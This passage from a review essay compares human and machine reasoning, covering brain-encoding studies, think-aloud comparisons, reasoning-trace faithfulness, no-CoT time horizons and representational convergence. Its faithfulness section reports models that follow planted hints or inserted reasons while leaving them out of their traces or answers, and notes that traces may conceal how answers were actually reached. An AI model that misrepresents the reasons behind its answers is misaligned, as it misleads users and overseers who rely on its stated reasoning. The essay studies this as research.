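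An r of 0.10 means the network accounts for about 1% of the variation in a voxel's signal. Much of that variation is noise, and studies of people listening to stories report similar correlations. Researchers usually estimate the noise by giving people the same experience twice, but that was impossible here because every game went differently. On the first level of Bait, 14 of 21 players had made a unique series of moves by the fifth step. Without a noise estimate, nobody knows how much of the predictable signal the models captured.

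EMPA's low score means less than DDQN's because the researchers used only a numerical summary of EMPA's current theory of the rules. That summary left out EMPA's planning and exploration, which might have predicted other brain activity.

### What the match depends on

Botos and colleagues changed the inputs to their predictions of brain activity to find out what the predictions depended on. Shuffling the network's activity in time made the predictions much worse, so the match with brain activity follows the game from moment to moment. Telling the models the true rules or cutting their record of earlier observations to a tenth made little difference. Both changes should have had a larger effect if the match depended on what a model had worked out about the game. The researchers conclude that the match comes from how the model represents the current state of the game, not from its planning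 or reasoning.

The match with brain activity doesn't require written reasoning, because the researchers recorded the model's activity before it wrote anything. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a model's reasoning resembles what happens in the brain of someone planning a move. The behavioural and brain results therefore support different claims, and the models rank differently on them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted brain activity best, while DeepSeek V3.2, which solved the most levels, was one of the weaker predictors.

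A separate team, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), used the same scans but showed their models pictures of the games. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* also found that models pretrained on human data predicted brain activity better than DDQN and EMPA. The advantage remained when the team compressed each model's activity to eight numbers, the same number they used for EMPA.

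Prompts did matter in this study. For one model, average r across the cortex rose from 0.029 with no text to 0.047 when the prompt asked it to analyse the game or choose a move. Scrambled text and requests to describe colours gave weaker matches. This suggests that a model's task can affect the match, even if extra knowledge of the rules doesn't. The result doesn't flatly contradict Botos and colleagues, who varied how much the prompt revealed about a game the model already had to play.

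Oota and colleagues also looked at written reasoning in a Qwen3.5 model. The model's activity at the end of the reasoning trace predicted brain activity less well than its activity at the final answer (0.012 against 0.031), but its average activity over the whole trace predicted brain activity about as well as the final answer did (0.036). It is too early to say whether written reasoning matches brain activity, because the results depend so much on which part of the trace is used.

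### Good predictions from coarse features

Researchers have mostly used encoding models to study language. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and concluded that language models and brains may share abstract structure. Larger models generally predicted brain activity better, but in one study that advantage shrank or reversed after the researchers controlled for larger models having more features to fit.

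The most detailed criticism concerns an influential 2021 study in which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, accounted for all the explainable variation in one set of brain recordings. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2021 study split its data at random, so sentences from one passage could appear in both the training and the test data. Brain signals drift slowly, so measurements taken close together are alike whatever the person is reading. Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model that represented only which measurements were close in time, and it predicted the brain recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better. When they held out whole passages instead, the dummy model scored zero, while GPT2-XL's predictions were less accurate than before but still useful.

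They then calculated how much of GPT2-XL's remaining success simple features could explain:

share = 1 − [R²(simple features and GPT2-XL) − R²(simple features)] / R²(GPT2-XL)

R² is the fraction of variation explained. If the simple features explain 9%, GPT2-XL explains 8% and the two together explain 10%, GPT2-XL adds 1 percentage point to the features, so the features account for 1 − 1/8, or about 88%, of what it explains. The features were a word's position in the passage and the rate at which words appeared. For one dataset, the researchers added static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. The features' share was above 80% in all three datasets. Position and word rate alone explained over 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict.

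The three datasets may not be typical. According to a review of the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025), the datasets had only ten, five and five participants and unusual designs, and most published studies avoid the splitting error. Hadidi and colleagues also say they are not criticising the whole field.

But the doubt about simple features also arises in a study with more people and a more natural task. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted brain activity in all three languages, but representations that account for context did not consistently predict it better than static word vectors. Yang and colleagues think that models and brains share stable information about words,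 which doesn't necessarily mean they process it the same way. The strictest test, Jia's *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), found no model whose match with brain activity survived every control.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026), however, reports that the features that predict brain activity are general ones central to how models represent language. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models became worse at tasks involving meaning and grammar, so the information that predicts brain activity seems to be information that models need.

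But a model can predict brain activity well and still be organised differently from the brain. In vision research, *Only Brains Align with Brains* examined how strongly each brain region resembles the others, a pattern that varies very little between people. Even the models with the best prediction scores often failed to reproduce this pattern.

Botos and colleagues avoided the splitting error by holding out whole groups of levels. Their controls for button presses, level and time rule out some simple explanations. But they did not control for simple features of the screen, such as the number of objects or the distance between the player and the nearest one, which would be the game's equivalent of word rate. These features might explain why the match was strongest in visual areas even though the models received the games as text. Botos and colleagues suggest instead that language carries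 a lot of information about how things look.

### Whether human text explains the result

The comparison with untrained networks shows that the match depends on learning. It doesn't show which kind of learning, because every reasoning model in the study had gone through both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Botos and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not control for what was in the training data.

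Text about games probably helped the reasoning models. Zelda and Lemmings borrow from famous video games, and Bait resembles the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The rules and level layouts are also on a public website, so some models may have trained on them. Colour names hide what an object is, but a model might still recognise a familiar arrangement of keys, doors and enemies. The volunteers had presumably met such games before too. DDQN and EfficientZero had no such background, so their poor results may be better evidence of the value of prior knowledge than of how reasoning models think.

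EMPA is evidence that human-like learning doesn't have to come from human text. It never trained on any, yet its discovery times were closer to people's than V4-Flash's were, and it repeated solved levels more like people than any reasoning model did. But its designers told it what kinds of rule to consider, so it got its human knowledge directly from them. Its success suggests that having good starting assumptions matters more than whether they came from text.

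Human language may matter more for the brain match. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that only models trained on human language correlate with brains. But that study used language tasks, where human text has an obvious advantage. If human text does produce the match, models don't need huge amounts of it. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

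Games that break familiar conventions could help separate these explanations. Botos and colleagues recommend games in which a safe object suddenly becomes deadly, and designers could also make keys dangerous from the start. If people and models both struggled on those levels, they would probably share expectations about how games work. Researchers would have to train a similar model on data that excludes writing about games, then test it on the same levels, to learn whether the original model got its expectations from text.

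## Human and model reasoning compared step by step

The brain scans don't show whether a model's written steps resemble a person's. Researchers can test this more directly by giving people and models the same problems, asking the people to think aloud, and comparing what they say with what the models write. We can learn about thinking from this comparison only if the words are related to how the person or model reached the answer.

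### The same elements in different amounts

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from the psychological literature. Four are properties of valid reasoning, such as logical coherence. Five are controls that steer reasoning, including self-awareness (judging what one knows and can do) and context awareness (taking account of circumstances and other people). Seven are ways of organising knowledge, such as by sequence or by cause. The other twelve are operations, such as checking a step, backtracking, and selective attention (picking out the details that matter).

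The researchers looked for these elements in 192,212 traces from 18 models. These include 18,000 traces for picture problems that came from existing datasets or from templates that other models had polished, so the main findings come from the 16 models that worked with text. To compare the models with people, the team wrote 30 problems that need no expertise. Ten were mathematical or scientific problems told as stories, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases involving several people's interests. The 236 volunteers produced 1,346 usable transcripts, and 15 models produced one trace per problem.

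One problem describes a close friend who takes a day or two to answer your texts but is attentive in person and active on social media. You feel hurt, and have to work out what is going on and what to do. One volunteer reasoned as a person in the friendship, blaming a mismatch in how the two friends communicate and explaining that they feel connected when they get quick replies. The volunteer would raise the issue calmly and, if the hurt continued, ask whether the friendship was meeting their needs. Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, identified the same mismatch in well over twice as many words, but reasoned as an outsider. It set itself a goal, broke down the situation "the user" had described, singled out the contrast between texting and meeting, and went through possible explanations.

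Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. Longer texts contain more elements, and the models wrote more, so the researchers adjusted each score s for the number of words w:

s′ = s × log 368 / log w

The adjustment for length leaves the score of a 368-word text, the median, unchanged and lowers the score of a text twice as long by about 10%. After this adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements were still more frequent in models than in people. Putting steps in sequence scored 67% higher in models. The three exceptions were context awareness, which scored 22% higher in people, self-awareness, which scored about 8% higher in people, and spatial organisation, which was almost absent from both.

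Part of the models' surplus probably comes from the method, because people thinking aloud skip the steps they have practised most. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the two human exceptions more notable. But a problem about "your" friend prompts people to draw on their own friendships, which a model doesn't have, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of problems.

The list of elements comes from human psychology, so it can't reveal a kind of step that only machines take. The probes that researchers used on AlphaZero had the same limitation. The models used every element on the list, but they would also do so if they were copying human writing, since people have written about checking, backtracking and setting goals for centuries. The order of the elements by frequency was nearly the same across models, with a correlation of 0.92, but six of the 16 text models were distilled from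 DeepSeek-R1, which was another of the 16.

### A language model as annotator

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, labelled the 192,000 traces because there were too many to label by hand. For each of 28 elements, it marked the passages that showed the element and scored it as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). Two people had earlier scored transcripts from 18 pilot volunteers, and the researchers revised GPT-4.1's instructions over several rounds to match those scores. This improved the instructions, but it doesn't establish how often the final labels would match a person's on new material. When two people and GPT-4.1 labelled research papers for the same 28 elements, their agreement was only moderate (0.593, where 1 is perfect).

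Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, measured agreement on traces directly, using 17 categories of their own. Experts labelled 9,841 reasoning steps and a Google model labelled another 267,693. The measure was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators each say "yes" to 90% of steps. They would agree on 82% by chance, so agreeing on 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. The model's kappa with the experts was 0.811 over all steps but 0.594 when every category counted equally, because the model did worse on rare categories such as explaining the cause of an error. If GPT-4.1 has the same weakness, its labels are fairly reliable for common elements but much less reliable for context awareness, one of the rarest elements in every model.

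Random mistakes would only blur the difference between people and models, but a bias might create one. The human transcripts were generated automatically from speech, with loose grammar and changes of direction, and a language model could easily be worse at recognising coherence in them than in tidy prose.

### What failure looks like

The average scores for right and wrong answers show the clearest contrast between people and models.

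| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning lost coherence, and some remarked that they were no good at this type of problem. The models' wrong traces were almost as coherent as their right ones. Li and colleagues suggest that people's speech follows their thought and so becomes incoherent when the thought does, whereas a language model may write locally consistent text by default. This would make sense for a system that learned to write mostly from finished, edited text.

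Part of the contrast may come from the grading. GPT-4.1 also decided which answers were right, and for questions with no set answer it compared each one with a response by Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. A sensible but rambling spoken answer could lose that comparison because it rambled, then score low on coherence for the same reason. GPT-4.1 marked 62% of the human transcripts wrong. Judging by the averages, it marked only about a fifth of the models' traces wrong, so the findings about failed model reasoning are based on about 90 examples.

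The models' failures did contain much less checking than their successes, but the type of problem may explain some of this. The models' score for checking fell by 0.76 from the story problems to the open-ended cases, while people's fell by 0.16. If models also failed more often on the open-ended cases, failure and lack of checking would go together even if neither caused the other. Li and colleagues think models check less on open-ended problems because training rewarded them for answers that a program can verify. People managed their goals and assessed their own abilities slightly more on the open-ended cases, while models did less of both.

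A check in a reasoning trace may also achieve little. Chen and colleagues found that when models double-checked an answer, they mostly skimmed it and rarely made substantive changes. Prompting them to reflect more thoroughly fixed 43 of 62 cases in which self-correction had failed.

### Starting before the problem is clear

Li and colleagues also compared the order of the elements, by linking each one to those that most often follow it. In the large collection of traces, models most often began by working forwards from the given facts, doing so in 36% of traces on routine calculations and 45% of those on diagnosis. The traces most likely to succeed began by picking out the relevant details. Similarly, experts in physics work out which principles a problem involves before solving it, while novices start from its surface features.

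The difference from people is less clear on the problems that both groups solved. In the open-ended cases, the typical sequence for models didn't include working forwards, and picking out details came third, compared with second for people. But the sequences that went with success shared five of seven elements. Li and colleagues think the elements behind success may reflect what any reasoner needs to solve problems, which is the convergence answer. However, models could have learned the same moves from solutions worked by humans.

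Instructions based on the successful sequences improved the strongest third of models by 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas and 9.7 on ill-structured problems as a whole, but made the weakest third slightly worse overall. It seems that capable models can represent a problem first but often don't unless prompted. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions, as well as the reference answers for questions without a set answer, so some of the gain could come from answers that sound more like Claude's.

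### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the hint appears in the trace. For example, a multiple-choice question might include a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B and its trace justifies B purely on the merits, the trace has left out a cause of the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) cites two studies, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and by Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which hints shifted models' answers even when the traces never mentioned them.

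*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a large test of this kind on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. In 11.8% of these cases, it mentioned the hint in neither its trace nor its final answer. More often, it mentioned the hint only in the trace, so someone who read only the answers would have missed over half of the cases. Models mentioned the hint in both places 58.8% of the time when it was a professor's opinion, but only in the trace 62.7% of the time when using it would be unethical.

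These percentages are rough. A model might have picked the same wrong option without the hint, in which case it had nothing to disclose. The percentages also depend on the judge. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic judge rated 69.7% of the traces faithful, while another rated 82.6% of the same traces faithful.

It is also unclear whether a hint causes a single bad step in the trace or slightly biases many steps, each of them defensible. *Thought Branches* proposes restarting the model many times from successive points in its trace and recording how often each answer comes up. A sudden jump in an answer's frequency at one sentence would suggest a single bad step, while a gradual change would suggest a bias that builds up.

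In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning traces that gave a reason to leave something out of the answer, for example that Einstein's name is best avoided because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted it. These reasons affected the models' answers, but the models didn't disclose them.

That influence is uneven. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, inserted complete, correct solutions to competition problems into three models' own reasoning traces. The models often continued with reasoning that questioned the solution or replaced it with a wrong one. The models were older and mostly small, and the solution abruptly interrupted another line of reasoning, so current models may well do better.

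### Right answers from invalid steps

A trace can't be a faithful account of a sound derivation unless its steps lead to the answer. That is hard to check in ordinary language, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial word problems for which a program has a record of how every quantity depends on the others. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut), the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a marsh contains. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, as hours do at 12, so each manatee has 21 + 18 = 16 organs, and a marsh has 21 × 16 = 14.

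The researchers trained small networks with 124 million weights on such problems and their solutions of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. A trace counted as valid only if every step used the right quantities and correct arithmetic. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. More than half of those invalid traces contained no arithmetic or formal error, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to notice anything wrong.

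Some of these correct answers must be luck, since always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. But luck probably doesn't account for all of them. At 23 operations, about 60% of attempts lacked a right answer, a valid trace, or both, and three in ten of those attempts still ended in the right answer. The check is also strict enough to fail a network that uses the number of manatees where it should use the number of glands, even though both are 21.

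The researchers then damaged the training traces on purpose. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Traces used in training | Problems of up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
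| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

Networks trained on traces from other problems wrote irrelevant working and still answered most of the shorter problems correctly. They did slightly worse than networks that wrote nothing, so the irrelevant working didn't help. Networks trained on lightly scrambled traces matched those trained on correct ones, even on longer problems, although none of the traces they wrote passed the check. The scrambled part still contained the names and numbers, and the networks could apparently use them without a readable order. A trace can therefore help a network solve a problem even if it is a poor record of how the network solved it.

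Earlier researchers had noticed that networks trained on these problems compute only what the question requires, and took this as evidence of planning. But the training solutions never contained an unnecessary step, and the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity instead, the networks sometimes kept computing towards the last one. The share of solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and to 9.6% in problems with more distractions.

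These networks are tiny and were not trained on human text or with reinforcement learning. The researchers accept that their results may not extend to large models, and say they measured validity, not faithfulness. But nothing in the training encouraged concealment, and longer problems alone made the networks' traces unreliable.

### Work done without writing

If a model can answer well without writing out steps, the steps it writes may be optional. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt had models answer competition problems immediately, with no written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of 907 fairly easy problems right. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised its score to 51%. Rows of dots, dummy Latin text, and repeating the problem worked about as well.

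The counting has no bearing on the problem, so the benefit must come from the extra room to compute. A language model passes every token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens. Filler tokens let more calculations run in parallel, but with L layers, the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before is still L. Writing out the reasoning removes this limit because each token the model chooses is fed back into the first layer. A trace of T tokens therefore allows up to about L × T steps in a row.

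Not all language models have this ability. Filler didn't help GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus was the first model Greenblatt tested that measurably benefited from filler or repeats. On a set of generated sums, filler helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a good deal but cut the score of its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, from 53% to 32%.

Researchers have also estimated how long a task models can do without writing, using a measure called a time horizon. If a task takes people t minutes, they assume that the model's chance of success is roughly

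p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon h is then the length of task at which the model succeeds half of the time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt put Opus 4.5 at about 3.5 minutes for mathematics, although the human times were the model's own estimates. A June 2026 study called *Think Fast* used a wider range of tests and put GPT-5.5 at about 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under one minute to about an hour. It predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

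By September 2026 that forecast looked much too slow. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) put the newer model's time horizon at between 15 and 40 minutes. Astra's almost perfect scores on ten of the tests made the curve hard to fit, so the researchers added ten imaginary tests of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that it would fail them all. Without these, the estimate would have been two and a half hours. The curve is also shallow, and even with the imaginary tests, Astra would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about a minute and a half.

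The result is some of the best behavioural evidence that a model can solve problems with an algorithm alien to ours. Someone who spends 20 minutes on a problem thinks one thought after another, most of them silently. A model that answers at once can take only as many sequential steps as it has layers. If it solves the same problem, it almost certainly uses a different algorithm, perhaps computing many things in parallel or drawing on similar problems from training. The model's human-sounding traces don't reveal this difference.

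### When the steps are necessary

Written reasoning still makes a large difference on harder problems. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's problems with it, compared with 51% with filler. In the experiment with artificial word problems, networks that wrote correct traces solved 98.8% of the 15-operation problems, while those that wrote no traces solved 24.7%.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a lower bound on how often a reasoning model's trace must contain steps that a single pass couldn't do. If no model answering in a single pass can get more than a fraction C of a task right, and the trace contains such steps on only a fraction λ of problems, then the reasoning model's accuracy is at most C + λ. So if the ceiling is 60% and the model scores 90%, its trace must contain such steps on at least 30% of the problems. When a model scores below the ceiling, deleting the whole trace may not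 lower its accuracy.

Evidence from inside models is consistent with this. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict the rest of a trace from the model's activity partway through it. If the model settled on an answer first and then wrote a justification, the probes should detect that answer early. On tasks that combine several steps, the probes detected it only after the model had done the relevant calculation. The study also tested whether probes could predict the next eight tokens and found little foresight, except on tasks with a regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. A probe can miss information stored in another form, so this doesn't completely rule out earlier planning.

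The tests of faithfulness therefore conflict less than they seem to. The hint experiments use multiple-choice questions, which a capable model can often answer without writing anything out first, so its trace can leave things out. On a long calculation, the trace has to contain the intermediate results in some form the model can use. As models become able to do longer tasks without writing out the steps, fewer tasks will require written steps.

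### What people and models leave out

Human reports are incomplete in similar ways. The shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right never gave position as a reason, much as a model may follow a hint but give other reasons for its answer. People also leave out the steps they have practised most, and models can leave out steps they can compute in a single forward pass. These explanations can still sound convincing because both people and models have learned what good reasons sound like.

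Models resemble the shoppers less when the hint appears in the trace but not in the answer. The shoppers seem not to have known what had influenced them. A model whose trace mentions the hint has that text available when it writes the answer, so the omission looks more like a person leaving out an embarrassing reason than a failure of self-knowledge. The causes may not be similar at all, though, since developers train models on what their answers should look like.

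Words also play different roles in human and model reasoning. When people think aloud, their thinking mostly goes on without the words, and crossing out a line of the transcript afterwards doesn't change the answer. A model's trace is part of what it computes with, so researchers can redirect the model by inserting a sentence. The filler tokens have no obvious human counterpart either, since counting to 300 aloud would probably distract people more than the extra time would help them. The networks trained on other problems' traces recited the solution to an unrelated problem and then gave the right answer to the one they had been asked, which would seem very odd in a person.

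Think-aloud records have limits, so psychologists treated each remark as a claim about a mental operation and compared it with an independent record of what the person did. Li and colleagues propose a similar test for each element of a model's reasoning trace. Researchers could change the outcome of a check, for example from "this is correct" to "this is wrong", and see whether the final answer changes to match. If changing checks and calculations altered the answer but changing remarks about confidence did not, readers would know which parts of a trace to trust.

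## Whether different networks arrive at the same representations

Researchers can check whether two models encode a problem similarly by comparing their internal activity. The steps the models write aren't a reliable guide, because models can write similar steps but encode the problem quite differently, or the reverse. A layer's representation of a photograph or a sentence is the list of numbers it produces in response. Researchers can compare which inputs each network represents as similar, but they can't compare the lists number by number, because the 212th number in one network has no particular relation to the 212th in another.

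### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that as networks improve, they come to represent inputs in similar ways, even if they were trained on different data, for different tasks or on different kinds of input, such as images or text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and under the hypothesis, networks trained on either converge on the same statistical model of the world behind them.

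Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. One is the number of tasks, since fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few (the idea behind the contravariance principle). Another is capacity. If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to be capable of expressing it, whereas two small networks may end up with different second-best ones. The last is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple solutions, and there are fewer of those.

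For one idealised kind of learner, they derived what the shared representation would be. The learner has to tell pairs of things that occur close together from pairs picked at random. Its best representation f satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant,

where the left side measures how similar the representations of a and b are, and P(a, b) is the chance of finding a and b together. If dogs and leads each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is about 3.9. For unrelated things the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. If every event matched exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these probabilities would be the same in pictures and in text, so both learners would end up with the same pattern of similarities.

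The real world doesn't meet that condition, because one sentence fits many pictures, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, can't be photographed. But the derivation works roughly for colours. Huh and colleagues mapped colours by which ones occur together in images, and colour words by which ones occur together in text. Both maps were close to the map of human colour perception. Human vision influenced both sources, because people wrote the text and engineers design cameras to record colours as people see them, so the match may not show independent convergence with people.

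### Counting shared neighbours

To measure likeness, Huh and colleagues find the k nearest neighbours of each item in each network and count how many the two networks have in common:

overlap = average over items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

Suppose one network processes photographs of five things, another processes the photographs' captions, and k is 2. For simplicity, each network places them on a line. The photograph network puts the wolf at 0, the dog at 1, the cat at 3, the car at 8 and the bus at 10. The caption network puts the cat at 0, the dog at 2, the wolf at 5, the bus at 9 and the car at 10.

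| Item | Nearest two, photograph network | Nearest two, caption network | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, bus | 1 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Car | bus, cat | bus, wolf | 1 |
| Bus | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 |

The networks share 7 of 10 neighbours, an overlap of 0.7, but two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average here (k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items). The score also does not measure how near the neighbours are. If both vehicles were a thousand units further from the animals in the photograph network, no entry in the table would change.

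Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image and caption, they checked how many of the ten nearest neighbours in the vision model's representation were also among the ten nearest in the language model's. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. Some of these vision models had trained only on images, so in those comparisons neither network could have learned the similarity from the other's kind of data.

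The highest overlap was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is a strong match obscured by noise or a poor match. They also note that narrow systems, such as one that only predicts protein structures, may not converge with others. They add that developers often try to imitate people, which could make networks more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

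### Correcting for chance

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies width and depth as the causes. A wider network uses more numbers to represent each input, and some measures find more accidental agreement between longer lists of numbers. A deeper network has more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one produces 768 scores, and the highest of these can be high by chance.

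Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each image had the wrong one, recalculated the best match, and repeated this many times. They took as a threshold τ the score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and corrected each real score s to

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 thus becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Neighbour overlap remained, and its correlation with the language models' ability stayed near 0.85. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of distances, the correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Even among close neighbours, the networks didn't agree on distances. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are near which. They name this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's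 student, who wrote about relations between things.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the surviving similarity extends further. They found that vision and language models also agree on a sparse set of links that connects all the items, but agree much less on distances.

### From a thousand pairs to 15 million

In a collection of 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Two networks might both match a photograph of a car with the only other vehicle in the set because the set contains no closer match. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose and a language model can find a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are sensible.

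*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection to 1 million and then 15 million pairs. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. The overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed much higher, at 0.35 to 0.62. When the researchers instead let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

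Short captions leave out most of what is in a picture, which could explain the mismatch, so Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words for a different set of photographs. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances, it reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. A lack of information that a few hundred words could supply therefore can't be the whole explanation.

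They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. The newer models scored higher than the old ones on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but their representations were no closer to the vision model's, so the original trend had levelled off. Better reasoning, at least as these tests measure it, no longer seems to bring a language model's representations closer to a vision model's.

An average over many images can also hide large differences between them. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) sorted the original 1,024 images by how closely four vision models agreed on each. The similarity between vision and language models was up to twice as high for the images with the most agreement. Researchers don't yet know what those images have in common. If they are plain pictures of familiar objects, the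 similarity might be weak evidence of how networks represent anything more abstract.

### How the choice of measure can create a disagreement

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies reach different conclusions partly because their tests differ in strength. Two networks that agree on every distance must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every item's neighbours. The reverse doesn't hold, as the example with the distant vehicles shows. The original hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, the strongest test, but its evidence came from shared neighbours, one of the weakest.

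A larger collection also makes the test stricter. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, while ten out of 15 million are less than the nearest ten-thousandth of 1%. In Shi and colleagues' own experiment, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images, while copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly diverged. The fall is therefore partly an effect of the collection's size, but it also depends on the networks, since it is much steeper for some pairs than for others. Koepke and colleagues make nearly the same point about size. The two teams seem to differ mostly on how fine-grained a match must be to count as convergence.

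Shi and colleagues also found that correcting for chance can itself create a trend. The threshold for CKA depends on the layer with the most accidental agreement, and in some model families it rises faster with model size than the score does. Among LLaMA models, the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 before the correction to −0.85 after it. When they chose the layers in advance instead of taking the best match, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that whether networks converge in the overall pattern of distances remains an open question.

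Even the neighbour result depends on how the numbers are prepared. In one family of language models, neighbour overlap rose with model size (a correlation of 0.84) when the team used Huh and colleagues' method, but fell with size (−0.92) when it scaled the numbers in another common way.

Some of the disagreement between networks is real, however. If a vision model and a language model only stretched the same distances differently, an increasing curve should convert one set into the other. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves to 136 pairs of models and found that they explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line did, so the models must order the distances differently.

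### The same comparison on reasoning problems

Photographs and captions don't require much reasoning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 language models 800 problems, 200 each on school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday events. They recorded each model's activity at the last token of the problem and compared models using CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

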